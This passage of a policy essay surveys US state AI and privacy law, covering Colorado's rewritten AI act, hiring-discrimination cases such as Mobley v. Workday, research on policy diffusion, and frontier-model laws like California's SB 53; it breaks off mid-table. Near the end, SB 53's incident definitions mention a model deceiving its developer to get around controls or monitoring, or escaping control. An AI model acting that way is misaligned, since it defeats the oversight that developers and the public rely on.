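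The section on liability confirms that both developers and deployers can be liable under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws and divides responsibility between them according to fault. It does not create a new ban on discrimination. If a court awards $100,000 and finds the developer 70% at fault, the developer's share is $70,000. A contract that makes the employer cover the developer's share is void. The developer is not liable under this section if the employer used the tool in a way the developer did not intend, advertise or contract for.

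Colorado's attorney general can skip the 60-day correction period for knowing or repeated violations, and the requirement to offer one expires in 2030. From January 2028 until then, the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office has brought and how many companies failed to correct violations in time. New York's hiring law requires no such report. Colorado's reports will cover only enforcement, however, and the act does not require anyone to measure whether hiring has become fairer.

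### Was the rewrite an improvement?

Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* counts the duty of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments among the most controversial parts of the 2024 act. One argument for dropping them is that an employer can check whether it sent a notice within 30 days but can't easily predict whether a court will find its care reasonable. Supporters can also argue that civil rights law already covers discriminatory results, and that a narrow act that takes effect is better than a broad one that legislators keep postponing.

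Critics can reply that each notice informs only one person, while discrimination by software usually becomes visible only as a pattern across many decisions. The 2024 act would have required companies to look for that pattern, but the rewrite does not. Existing civil rights law is a weak substitute because a plaintiff needs evidence of the same pattern and may not know there is any reason to sue.

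The critics are right about this gap, but the impact assessments might not have filled it. Companies would have assessed their own systems without an outside auditor, and the public would not have seen the results. New York's published audits had serious flaws even though outside auditors conducted them. Colorado dropped the assessments before it could learn whether they worked.

### The attorney general's unfinished rules

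The rewritten act requires the attorney general to adopt rules by 1 January 2027 and takes effect that day whether or not the rules are ready. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* records a first draft on 11 August 2026 and a comment period running to at least 26 October. The office issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a public hearing on 26 October, but does not appear to have adopted final rules by early December.

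The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would make the notice after a rejection much more informative than the act's text requires. The employer would have to give specific main reasons, such as credit score and length of employment, rather than cite "internal standards." If the rejection rested on a score, the employer would have to disclose the score and the data behind it. An employer that could not explain how the software influenced the decision would violate the act, so using a tool whose workings neither the employer nor the vendor understood would be risky.

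These requirements bring back the statement of reasons that legislators left out of the rewrite. A company could argue in court that the attorney general lacks the power to restore it, although the act directs the office to clarify what the notices must contain. The law firm Seyfarth expects the rules to require much more of companies than the statute alone suggests.

The August draft would also apply to firms that build hiring products on another company's general-purpose model. These firms would have to obtain the model developer's documents as far as possible and pass them to the employer, but only if they sell their own product for consequential decisions.

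Business groups object most to the October draft's test for whether a tool influenced a decision. The draft presumes influence if the decision-maker saw an output about the person and the final decision was consistent with it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argues for the US Chamber of Commerce that this treats agreement as proof of causation. A recruiter who independently reaches the same conclusion as an accurate tool would trigger the presumption.

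The objection is logically sound, but the employer could rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the recruiter independently reviewed substantial information. Without a presumption, an employer could assert that its recruiters decide independently, and the attorney general would have to prove otherwise. The employer has the records and employs the recruiter, so it is better placed to know. New York's experience shows the risk of letting employers decide for themselves whether a law applies.

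Crenshaw also objects that employers would have to name every data source, including those used by their vendors, and asks for at least 12 months after the final rules before the duties begin. The attorney general's office has offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups also complained about conflicts with existing laws. Consumer advocates want stricter rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) called the draft a positive step but told the hearing that many of the draft's rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility.

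### Discrimination law applied to software

Federal law imposes liability for discriminatory results through disparate impact claims. The Supreme Court recognised these claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), which concerned the company's tests and diploma requirements. Employers can usually defend a practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary to the business.

Illinois's House Bill 3773, in force since 1 January 2026, amends the state's Human Rights Act to apply this principle to AI. An employer may not use AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal in a way that has the effect of discriminating against a protected class, and may not use postal codes as a proxy for one. The employer must also notify "an employee" that it uses AI for these purposes, a wording that leaves it uncertain whether job applicants are entitled to notice. The law does not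 require audits or impact assessments. A person who suspects discrimination files a charge with the state's Department of Human Rights and may later sue.

California's Civil Rights Council, which writes rules under the state's employment discrimination law, took a similar approach in regulations effective 1 October 2025. They cover any computational process that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one, so they still apply when a recruiter approves the software's choices. Employers must keep the related records for four years. The regulations also treat a firm that screens applicants on an employer's behalf as the employer's agent, even if it uses software.

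The California regulations do not require employers to test for bias, but courts may consider whether an employer tested, how recent and thorough the tests were, and how the employer responded to the results. This gives employers some of the incentive to test that Colorado's duty of care would have created. The incentive is weaker if employers think a lawsuit is unlikely, and a test that finds bias can help a plaintiff if the employer does nothing about it.

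### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, applied for more than 100 jobs through systems run by Workday, a company that sells hiring software to employers, and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. Because Workday would not have been his employer, he had to show that civil rights statutes still applied to it.

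In July 2024 a federal court in California let Mobley's case against Workday proceed. The court found it plausible that Workday acts as employers' agent when they delegate part of their hiring authority to its software, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024). The judge wrote that an "artificial distinction" between software and human decision-makers could "gut" anti-discrimination law, according to Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*. Under her reasoning, a firm that merely supplies a spreadsheet would not be an agent, because it takes no part in choosing candidates. She rejected Mobley's alternative argument that Workday was an employment agency.

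In May 2025 the court conditionally certified the age discrimination claim as a collective action, which people must opt in to join. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that the group may include millions of applicants. Mobley can notify them of the case, but Workday can challenge the certification after the two sides exchange evidence.

HR Dive reports that Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination statute does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have taken that view, but neither covers California. The court did not end the case on this argument, and in its latest ruling, in June 2026, it refused to dismiss the central claims, according to CXM's *What the Workday Ruling Means for AI Hiring Discrimination* (2026). Duane Morris stresses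 that this was not a final ruling on the merits. No court has found that Workday's software discriminates.

A win for Mobley could affect far more hiring than a win against a single employer, because many employers use Workday's software. Evidence exchanged in the case could also show how Workday's tools treated different groups, which rejection notices and most of New York's audits cannot reliably do.

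Private plaintiffs now have less federal help. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, supported Mobley earlier in the case. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the commission later deleted the guidance it had cited, and that President Trump ordered it in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact in enforcement. The order does not prevent private suits, but it leaves more of the enforcement to private plaintiffs and the states.

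Before this change, the EEOC had settled one case over automated hiring. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 over allegations that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. An applicant discovered the rule by submitting two applications that differed only in birth date. That method works when a program applies a fixed age limit, but it reveals much less about a program that weighs hundreds of factors.

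### Notices, explanations and opt-outs

Illinois passed one of the earliest laws on AI in hiring, the *Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act*, which took effect in 2020. An employer that uses AI to analyse recorded interviews must tell applicants beforehand, explain how the AI works and what general characteristics it evaluates, and get their consent. It must delete a video within 30 days of an applicant's request. An employer that relies only on AI to choose whom to interview in person must also report the race and ethnicity of the applicants to a state agency. But the act sets no penalty and creates no right to sue, and it does not require the employer to offer another kind of interview to someone who refuses.

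Applicants have relied on Illinois's older biometric law instead. In *Deyerler v. HireVue*, people who had recorded video interviews sued the software's supplier, alleging that it had scanned their faces without the required consent. In 2024 a federal judge let most of the case proceed. The biometric law was more useful to them than a law written for their situation because it let them sue for fixed damages.

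California's privacy agency has written separate rules on automated decisions that companies must follow from 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that the rules cover only companies above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in yearly revenue or the personal data of 100,000 people or households. They apply only if software substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a person who understands the software's output reviews it with the other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently.

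A covered company must tell applicants beforehand how it will use the software and afterwards give them access to the software's output about them. It must also let them opt out or appeal to a human reviewer. The opt-out does not apply if a hiring tool only assesses ability to do the job and works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Employers will probably rely on this exception often, and applicants cannot easily check whether it applies.

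Connecticut's CART Act began to impose duties on 1 October 2026. Employers that give the mass-layoff notices required by federal law must also disclose whether the layoffs involved AI, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). These disclosures could show officials how often employers attribute job losses to AI, although employers can avoid doing so by describing the layoffs as a reorganisation.

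### Which rules have an enforcement record

Only the older discrimination laws have a public record of cases about hiring software. The newer rules are either too recent to have one or lack a means of enforcement.

| Rules | In force | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal discrimination law | Since the 1960s | iTutorGroup settlement, with *Mobley* pending |
| Illinois video interview act | Since 2020 | No known case, and no penalty |
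| California civil rights regulations | Since October 2025 | No known case |
| Illinois House Bill 3773 | Since January 2026 | No known case |
| Connecticut CART Act | Since October 2026 | No known case |
| California privacy rules on automated decisions | From January 2027 | None |
| Colorado 2024 act | Never | None |
| Colorado 2026 act | From January 2027 | None |

California's privacy agency has enforced other duties to job applicants. In 2025 it fined the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million for violations that included failing to tell applicants about their privacy rights.

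### One rejected applicant

Suppose Ruth, who is 54, applies for a payroll job at a large company with offices in several states. Software scores applicants out of 100, and a recruiter rejects everyone below 60 without opening their files. Ruth scores 48 because the software missed 12 years of experience that her résumé lists in an unusual format. She also suspects that the software gives older applicants lower scores.

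Connecticut's layoff disclosure does not help her, because she never had the job. In Illinois, she may learn that the company uses AI, if the notice covers applicants, but she has no right to her score, the reasons for it or a human review. She can still file a discrimination charge and eventually sue, and a lawsuit would let her demand the company's records. The state law is especially useful to her because Illinois is in the Seventh Circuit, where job applicants cannot bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute.

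In California, she can also file a charge and sue, perhaps naming the software vendor, and the law requires the company to have kept its records. From January 2027, she should receive a notice before the company uses the software and be able to ask for her score and how the software produced it. She has these privacy rights because the recruiter never opened her file. If a trained recruiter had read her résumé, considered the score and made the decision, the privacy rules would not apply.

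She would learn the most in Colorado. From January 2027 the company must tell her within 30 days that software helped to reject her, and under the August draft it would also have to disclose her score and the main reasons for it. She could then discover the missing 12 years and have the omission corrected. She could not demand a new score. She could ask for a human review, but the company may have filled the job by then.

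The Colorado notice would not show her how other people over 50 scored. The August draft allows employers to publish general statistics about the software's results but does not require them to. If she suspects age discrimination, she can sue under the state's older anti-discrimination law, but she would have to find the evidence of a pattern herself. If the company never sends the notice or ignores her request for a review, she can only complain to the attorney general. Legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to implement the act in the budget year it takes effect, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time.

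## Why some state laws were copied and others were not

Colorado rewrote its AI act before any employer had to obey it, so other states never had results to study. States have copied some technology laws quickly and left others alone for more than 15 years. Political scientists call the spread of a policy from one government to another *policy diffusion*. Whether states serve as laboratories depends as much on why a law spreads as on how many states adopt it.

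### Four routes by which a policy spreads

*The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) distinguishes four ways policies spread between governments. In *learning*, a government adopts a policy because the policy succeeded elsewhere. In *economic competition*, it considers how its neighbours' rules will affect local business. A city may put off a smoking ban, for example, if diners would drive to the next town instead. In *imitation*, a government copies another in order to resemble it, whatever the policy's effects. In *coercion*, a higher level of government pushes it to act or stops it from acting, through grant conditions or preemption.

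Shipan and Volden tested whether learning, imitation, economic competition and coercion affected the spread of smoking rules among the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000. A city was more likely to adopt a rule if many people elsewhere in the state already lived under one, which they took as a sign of learning. It was also more likely to adopt one if the nearest larger city had done so, which they took as a sign of imitation, and less likely if the surrounding cities had none, a sign of competition. Coercion came from state laws that barred or limited local rules, which cut a city's odds of adopting one by 94%.

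The researchers separated learning from imitation partly by timing. A city that merely copies a bigger neighbour should do so soon or lose interest, while the lessons of other cities' experience should influence it for longer. When they used data from two years earlier, the bigger neighbour's influence fell by nearly half and the learning effect by less than a quarter. But they could not measure whether each city's rule had worked, so their figure for learning reflects only the opportunity to learn.

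Volden (2006), in *States as Policy Laboratories*, had a better test because he could distinguish successful programmes from failing ones. He studied the Children's Health Insurance Program, which gives states federal money to insure children in low-income families and lets them design much of the coverage. He compared pairs of states each year from 1998 to 2001 to see whether one had changed its programme to resemble the other's. States were more likely to copy successful programmes than failing ones, especially when the change lowered costs. Imitation of admired states would not by itself explain this preference for success. States also tended to copy those with similar politics, populations and budgets, not only their neighbours.

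Later research is less encouraging. The Batten School's *New Research Confirms States' Likelihood to Learn From One Another's Failures* describes Volden's work on welfare rules, in which conservative states rarely abandoned policies that had already failed in liberal ones. *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) tracks 602 state policies from the 1950s to the 2010s. Before 2000, a state was most likely to adopt a policy if nearby states had done so. Since then, the strongest predictor has been adoption by states under the same party's control, and the influence of party has grown for both effective and ineffective policies.

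Similar laws do not prove that policy spread from one state to another, since states may react separately to the same problem. Volden, Ting and Carpenter argue that earlier research could not distinguish these two explanations, according to adambrown.info's summary of *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*. This is less of a problem for technology laws, which often repeat whole clauses from other states' laws.

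### Breach notification

California passed the first breach notification law in 2002. It required companies and state agencies to tell people when hackers took certain personal data about them, such as names with Social Security numbers. In February 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint told about 35,000 Californians that criminals had obtained their records. Under pressure from other states, it then notified about 145,000 people nationwide. Legislators elsewhere could see that their own residents might have heard nothing without California's law.

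By the end of 2009, 45 states had data breach notification laws. South Dakota and Alabama were the last to pass one, a week apart in March 2018, according to Quarles' *One Is the Loneliest Number*.

Most of the states that copied data breach disclosure laws did so before there was evidence that the laws reduced identity theft. In June 2008, when 43 states had passed such laws, Sasha Romanosky of Carnegie Mellon University said there did not seem to be any evidence that they did (news report reposted on the BreachExchange mailing list, 2008). With more years of data, *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. Breaches caused at most 35% of known identity theft, so the laws prevented at most about 2% of the total.

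The researchers could make this estimate because states passed their laws in different years. They compared the identity theft reports made to the Federal Trade Commission from each state, in half-year periods, before and after each law. An earlier draft by Romanosky and colleagues explains that they did not count breaches because companies disclose more of them once a law requires it, so even a law that worked perfectly could appear to cause breaches.

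Aniket Kesari, a legal scholar, has since compared the laws' different designs. According to his abstract, reprinted in Consumer Law & Policy Blog's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*, the basic duty to notify consumers had little effect, and so did a private right of action. Requiring companies to notify state regulators as well cut reports of identity theft by about 10%, while requiring them to report even low-risk breaches raised those reports by 4%. State experiments are supposed to produce findings like these, but states had already chosen their designs. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) also describes the laws' effectiveness as "far from settled".

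### Twenty-seven copies of California's student privacy law

Legislators in 25 states introduced bills based on SOPIPA, California's ban on selling pupils' data or using it for advertising, within about a year (*Student Data Privacy Legislation 2015*, 2015). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Student Privacy State Laws* lists ten states that limited companies' use of student data in 2015, before SOPIPA itself took effect. Maryland's law was in force by that July, six months before SOPIPA (Dissent, *Privacy and Ed-tech in 2016*, 2016).

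*When It Comes to Virtual Learning, Privacy Isn't as Easy as 2+2=4*, published by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit during the pandemic, lists 24 other states and the District of Columbia as having laws similar to California's. The Future of Privacy Forum's list adds Montana (2019), New Jersey (2020) and Florida (2023), for a total of 27 states. Student Privacy Compass' *State Laws* used a stricter test of similarity and counted only 12 states at the end of 2016, fewer than the broader lists show for that date.

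California did not enforce SOPIPA until November 2025, so none of these states could have learned from its enforcement. They had, however, seen the collapse of inBloom, the shared database of student records that parents rejected in 2014.

Organised sponsors also helped some laws spread. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, backed SOPIPA in California and promoted it elsewhere. Cooley's *Student Data Privacy* (2015) reports that legislators adjusted the 2015 versions to meet the industry's concerns. In 2013 Oklahoma passed a different type of law, which mainly regulates data that the state itself holds. It won the support of the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that circulates model bills, and a handful of states copied it in whole or part, according to Education Week (2014). The American Civil Liberties Union had less success with its model bill. Government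 Technology found that nine states had introduced it in 2016 and none had yet passed it, although the District of Columbia enacted similar provisions that year.

### General privacy laws

California passed the first general consumer privacy law in 2018, but most states that later passed one followed Virginia's 2021 version. Virginia's act lets residents see, correct, delete and copy the data a company holds on them, and opt out of its sale and of targeted advertising. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and a company first gets 30 days to fix a violation.

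Privacy lawyers often call the country's most widely copied privacy text the Washington model, as LexBlog (2026) does, because it comes from a bill in Washington State. Washington's legislature considered the bill several times from 2019 but never passed it, largely because the two chambers disagreed over whether consumers should be able to sue. Virginia adopted the approach without a right to sue, with support from Microsoft and Amazon.

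Byte Back (2026) counts 20 states with general privacy laws at the start of 2026 and 24 after Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Vermont passed theirs. Some tallies are one lower because they leave out Florida, whose law applies mainly to companies with revenue above $1 billion. In November, a technology trade group also counted four new laws for the year (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation*).

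Comprehensive privacy laws are an exception to the partisan pattern that DellaVigna and Kim found. Democratic-led states such as California and Connecticut have them, as do Republican-led states such as Texas and Tennessee. Alabama's bill passed 104–0 in the House and 34–0 in the Senate, according to DLA Piper's *U.S.: Alabama Becomes 21st State to Enact Comprehensive Privacy Law* (2026). Consumer advocates see the broad agreement as a sign that the laws are weak. LexisNexis' *Consumer and Privacy Watchdog Groups Continue to Ding State Consumer Data Privacy* (2025) reports that EPIC and the Public Interest Research Group found that the recent laws "largely fail to adequately protect consumers."

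### Why Illinois's right to sue did not spread

The central feature of BIPA, the Illinois biometric law, is a right to sue for fixed damages without proving harm. No other state appears to have copied it, though legislators in New York, Maryland and Massachusetts, among others, have introduced bills with a similar right. Washington's 2023 health data act comes closest, but it lets people sue only if they have suffered an injury to business or property.

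Two cities went further than any of these states. Since 2021, New York City has required shops, restaurants and entertainment venues that collect customers' biometric data to post a sign. A customer can sue for $500 over a missing sign, but only after giving the business 30 days to put one up. Portland, Oregon, bars private businesses from using face recognition in places open to the public and lets people sue for $1,000 for each day of a violation.

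BIPA's consent rule did spread. Most laws on the Virginia model require consent before a company processes biometric data to identify someone. But they generally exempt data about employees, so they would not have covered White Castle's fingerprint scans, and they leave enforcement to the attorney general. Colorado extended its biometric rules to employers in a 2024 amendment but did not add a right to sue.

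Fear of lawsuits explains much of why other states did not copy BIPA's right to sue, though probably not why none did before 2015, when hardly anyone sued under it. After Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a BIPA lawsuit, business groups in other states could point to Illinois as a warning, and some governors agreed with them. Vermont's legislature passed a privacy bill in 2024 that would have let consumers sue some large companies. Governor Phil Scott vetoed it, citing that right among his objections, and signed a different privacy law in June 2026.

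### Bias audits and the Colorado model

Several legislatures considered requiring audits like New York City's. A New Jersey bill from December 2022 would have banned the sale of hiring software that had not undergone a bias audit in the previous year. A New York State bill would have required employers to commission a yearly analysis of disparate impact. In 2021, District of Columbia Attorney General Karl Racine proposed a bill that would have required yearly audits of algorithms used for decisions on jobs, housing and credit. None of these bills appears to have become law.

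Early sponsors introduced these bills before January 2024, when a Cornell study showed how few employers had posted audits, so they were copying an untested idea. Later legislators had good reason to avoid it, but nobody has shown that the New York findings changed their votes, and employers opposed such bills from the start.

Colorado's 2024 act grew out of a working group, led by Connecticut state senator James Maroney, in which legislators from more than 40 states discussed common approaches to AI. Maroney's own similar bill passed the Connecticut Senate in 2024 and 2025. It died in the House both times after Governor Ned Lamont, a fellow Democrat, signalled that he would not support it.

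Virginia came closest to following Colorado. Its House Bill 2094 would have required developers and deployers to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination in consequential decisions. The bill was narrower than Colorado's act because it covered a system only if the output was the principal basis for the decision. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on 24 March 2025. He argued that the bill would especially burden smaller firms and start-ups and that existing laws already dealt with discrimination.

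No other state appears to have enacted Colorado's duty of care, and Colorado dropped it in 2026. Opponents came from both parties. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the Colorado act and then pressed legislators to change it.

### How Texas narrowed its AI act

Texas started with a bill much like Colorado's. In December 2024 Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, filed House Bill 1709, which would have imposed a duty of reasonable care and impact assessments on companies using high-risk AI. In March 2025 he replaced it with House Bill 149, which dropped both requirements for private companies. Governor Greg Abbott signed it in June, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 as the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act.

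The Texas act forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, to discriminate unlawfully, or to violate constitutional rights. It also bars AI built solely to produce child sexual abuse material. Government bodies may not use AI for social scoring and must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system.

Under the Texas act, a disparate impact alone does not prove intent to discriminate. For the hospital whose software rejects older nurses more often, the state attorney general would also have to show that the hospital intended this. Employers almost never write down such an intention. The act therefore adds little to ordinary discrimination law for hiring software, although federal and state civil rights claims remain available.

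Only the attorney general can enforce the Texas act, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the violation. Penalties are $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not. A company has a defence if it finds the fault through its own testing or substantially follows NIST's risk framework. The act creates an advisory council and a *sandbox*, in which approved companies can test AI systems for up to 36 months with some state rules suspended. It also overrides city and county rules on AI, so Austin could not pass its own version of New York City's audit law.

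### Testing three explanations

| Design | First passed | Spread by early December 2026 | What other states could know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach notification | California, 2002 | All 50 states by 2018 | No estimated benefit until 45 states had acted |
| Ban on selling student data | California, 2014 | 27 more states and the District of Columbia | No enforcement in California until 2025 |
| General privacy law | California, 2018 | 24 states, most on the Virginia model | Virginia's text came from a bill that never passed |
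| Right to sue over biometric data | Illinois, 2008 | No other state, but narrower versions in two cities | Costly lawsuits from 2015 |
| Bias audit | New York City, 2021 | No state | Few published audits by 2024 |
| Duty of care for AI decisions | Colorado, 2024 | No other state, and Colorado dropped it | Nothing, since it never took effect |

Evidence of success explains very little of this pattern. Shipan and Volden (2021), in *Why Bad Policies Spread (and Good Ones Don't)*, argue that states learn from each other only if they can observe an experiment, have time to learn from it, and have officials with the right incentives and expertise. The health insurance case Volden studied met these conditions better than any of the technology laws did. States copied breach notification laws, student privacy laws and the Virginia model before anyone had measured their effects. Legislators may well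 have learned how easily the bills passed, but not whether the laws worked.

*Model bills and lobbying* explain more of the difference. The bills that other states copied usually had an organised sponsor and an industry willing to accept them. The ACLU's student privacy bills had a sponsor but not the industry's acceptance. But industry support does not explain the spread of breach notification laws, which states kept passing even though companies pressed Congress for years for a single national law.

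*Low cost to the regulated* best fits the pattern of copying, especially the low cost of complying with one more state's law. A company that has built a system to answer deletion requests from 20 states can add another cheaply. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Alabama Enacts Comprehensive Privacy Law* says that Alabama's act adds little for a business with a mature compliance programme. Similarly, a company that must notify its Californian customers of a data breach can send the same letter to the rest.

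Statutory damages don't get cheaper in this way, because residents of each new state can bring their own claims. Companies therefore have a reason to resist each copy of BIPA as hard as the last, while their resistance to copies of the Virginia model should fade as more states pass them. Threatening to relocate gives companies little leverage in either case. Solove (2026) notes in *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* that all the general privacy laws apply to out-of-state companies that do business in the state or collect its residents' data.

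### Did the least demanding laws spread most?

States copied weak enforcement more readily than strong enforcement, but some of the duties they copied were demanding. SOPIPA bans the sale of pupils' data even when parents consent, and 27 states followed it. Many states adopted BIPA's consent rule once legislators had separated it from the right to sue.

Some undemanding laws hardly spread. No state appears to have copied Washington's 2017 biometric law, which has broad exceptions. Illinois's video interview act sets no penalty, yet the closest law elsewhere is a 2020 Maryland law that requires an applicant's consent before an employer uses face recognition in an interview. Neither the Washington law nor the Illinois law had a national sponsor, and companies had little to gain if other states copied them.

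Some late adopters have passed stricter laws than early adopters did. Alabama, the last state to pass a breach notification law, added a duty to keep data reasonably secure, according to McDonald Hopkins' *50 out of 50*. Maryland's 2024 privacy law bans the sale of sensitive data, which the Virginia model allows with consent. States also tighten these laws after passing them. Kibby's *New threads in the patchwork* describes many proposed amendments, some of which repeat language from other states' laws. Louisiana built a later tightening into its 2026 act. On 31 July 2027, seven months after the law takes effect, companies will lose the right to 30 days to correct a violation, according to Concord (2026).

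## State laws on developers of general-purpose models

No other state adopted the duty of care in Colorado's 2024 AI act. But in September 2025 California enacted a law on the companies that build the most capable AI models, and within ten months New York and Illinois had passed versions of it. These *frontier laws* bind the developer, whereas most of the older laws on fingerprints, school software and hiring mainly bind the school, shop or employer that uses a system. Frontier laws also impose duties before anyone has put the model to a particular use. Legislators wrote them to prevent rare events that could kill dozens of people or cause $1 billion in damage, so there are few past cases to study.

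### The bill Newsom vetoed

California's first attempt was SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener wrote and the legislature passed in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* lists other requirements, including extensive testing, a way to shut the model down and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

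Eight California members of Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) describes this as an unusual intervention in state business. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, arguing in his veto message that a law on only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, such as whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Fisher Phillips attributes the veto to fears that the bill would hurt California's ability to compete in AI.

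Newsom's objection about use is an argument for laws like Colorado's, which regulate AI according to the decisions it affects. But SB 53, which he signed exactly a year after the veto, does not take that approach and keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations. It differs from the vetoed bill mainly in demanding less of developers, so the burden on them probably mattered more to him than which models were covered.

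### What SB 53 requires

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their 2025 report proposed that developers design their own safety practices while the state checks their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains the reasoning. Legislators may lock in bad rules if they act early or leave people unprotected if they wait, so the first law should produce evidence for later ones. Few state technology laws have aimed so explicitly at learning. The study's contributors are not neutral, however. One co-led the expert group, and some have since gone to work for Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives developers' reports.

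SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a *frontier developer* as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 useful operations a second, would pass that threshold in about 12 days. Most of the law's duties apply only to *large frontier developers*, those whose revenue, together with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A start-up with revenue of $40 million that trains such a model has only a few duties, and a company that trains only a small model specialised in biology has none, whatever its revenue.

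A large frontier developer must publish a *frontier AI framework* that explains how it handles *catastrophic risk*. The act defines this as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. The framework must explain how the developer tests for dangerous abilities, reduces the risks, protects the model from theft, uses outside evaluators and responds to incidents. It must also cover the developer's internal use of its models.

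The act lets each company decide the content of these practices. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". But a company must follow the framework it publishes and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It can revise the framework if it publishes the change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

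Every frontier developer must also publish a *transparency report* when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report describes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services, the agency that handles disasters, a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

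SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of *critical safety incident*:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such deception.

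California's *SB 53* gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A previous version of the bill would have sent the reports to the attorney general and set the threshold for catastrophe at 100 deaths, according to an earlier analysis by the Assembly committee. The public cannot request the reports, because *SB 53* exempts them from the state's public records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary every year.

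Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) also describes new protections for whistleblowers. A large developer must give staff an anonymous channel for reporting dangers, and it may not punish covered employees who warn the authorities about them. But Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The act covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the company's servers and learns that colleagues have faked a safety test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

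Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53's duties on developers, through civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The act lets covered employees sue over retaliation but does not let people harmed by a model sue. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the loss of safety and liability provisions to lobbying by the technology industry.

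### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter bill. It originally required outside audits, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill in June 2025, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The version they passed still barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

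Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. In her memorandum, she criticized broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. It replaced much of the bill with California's approach and dropped the ban on release. It also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

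| Provision | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
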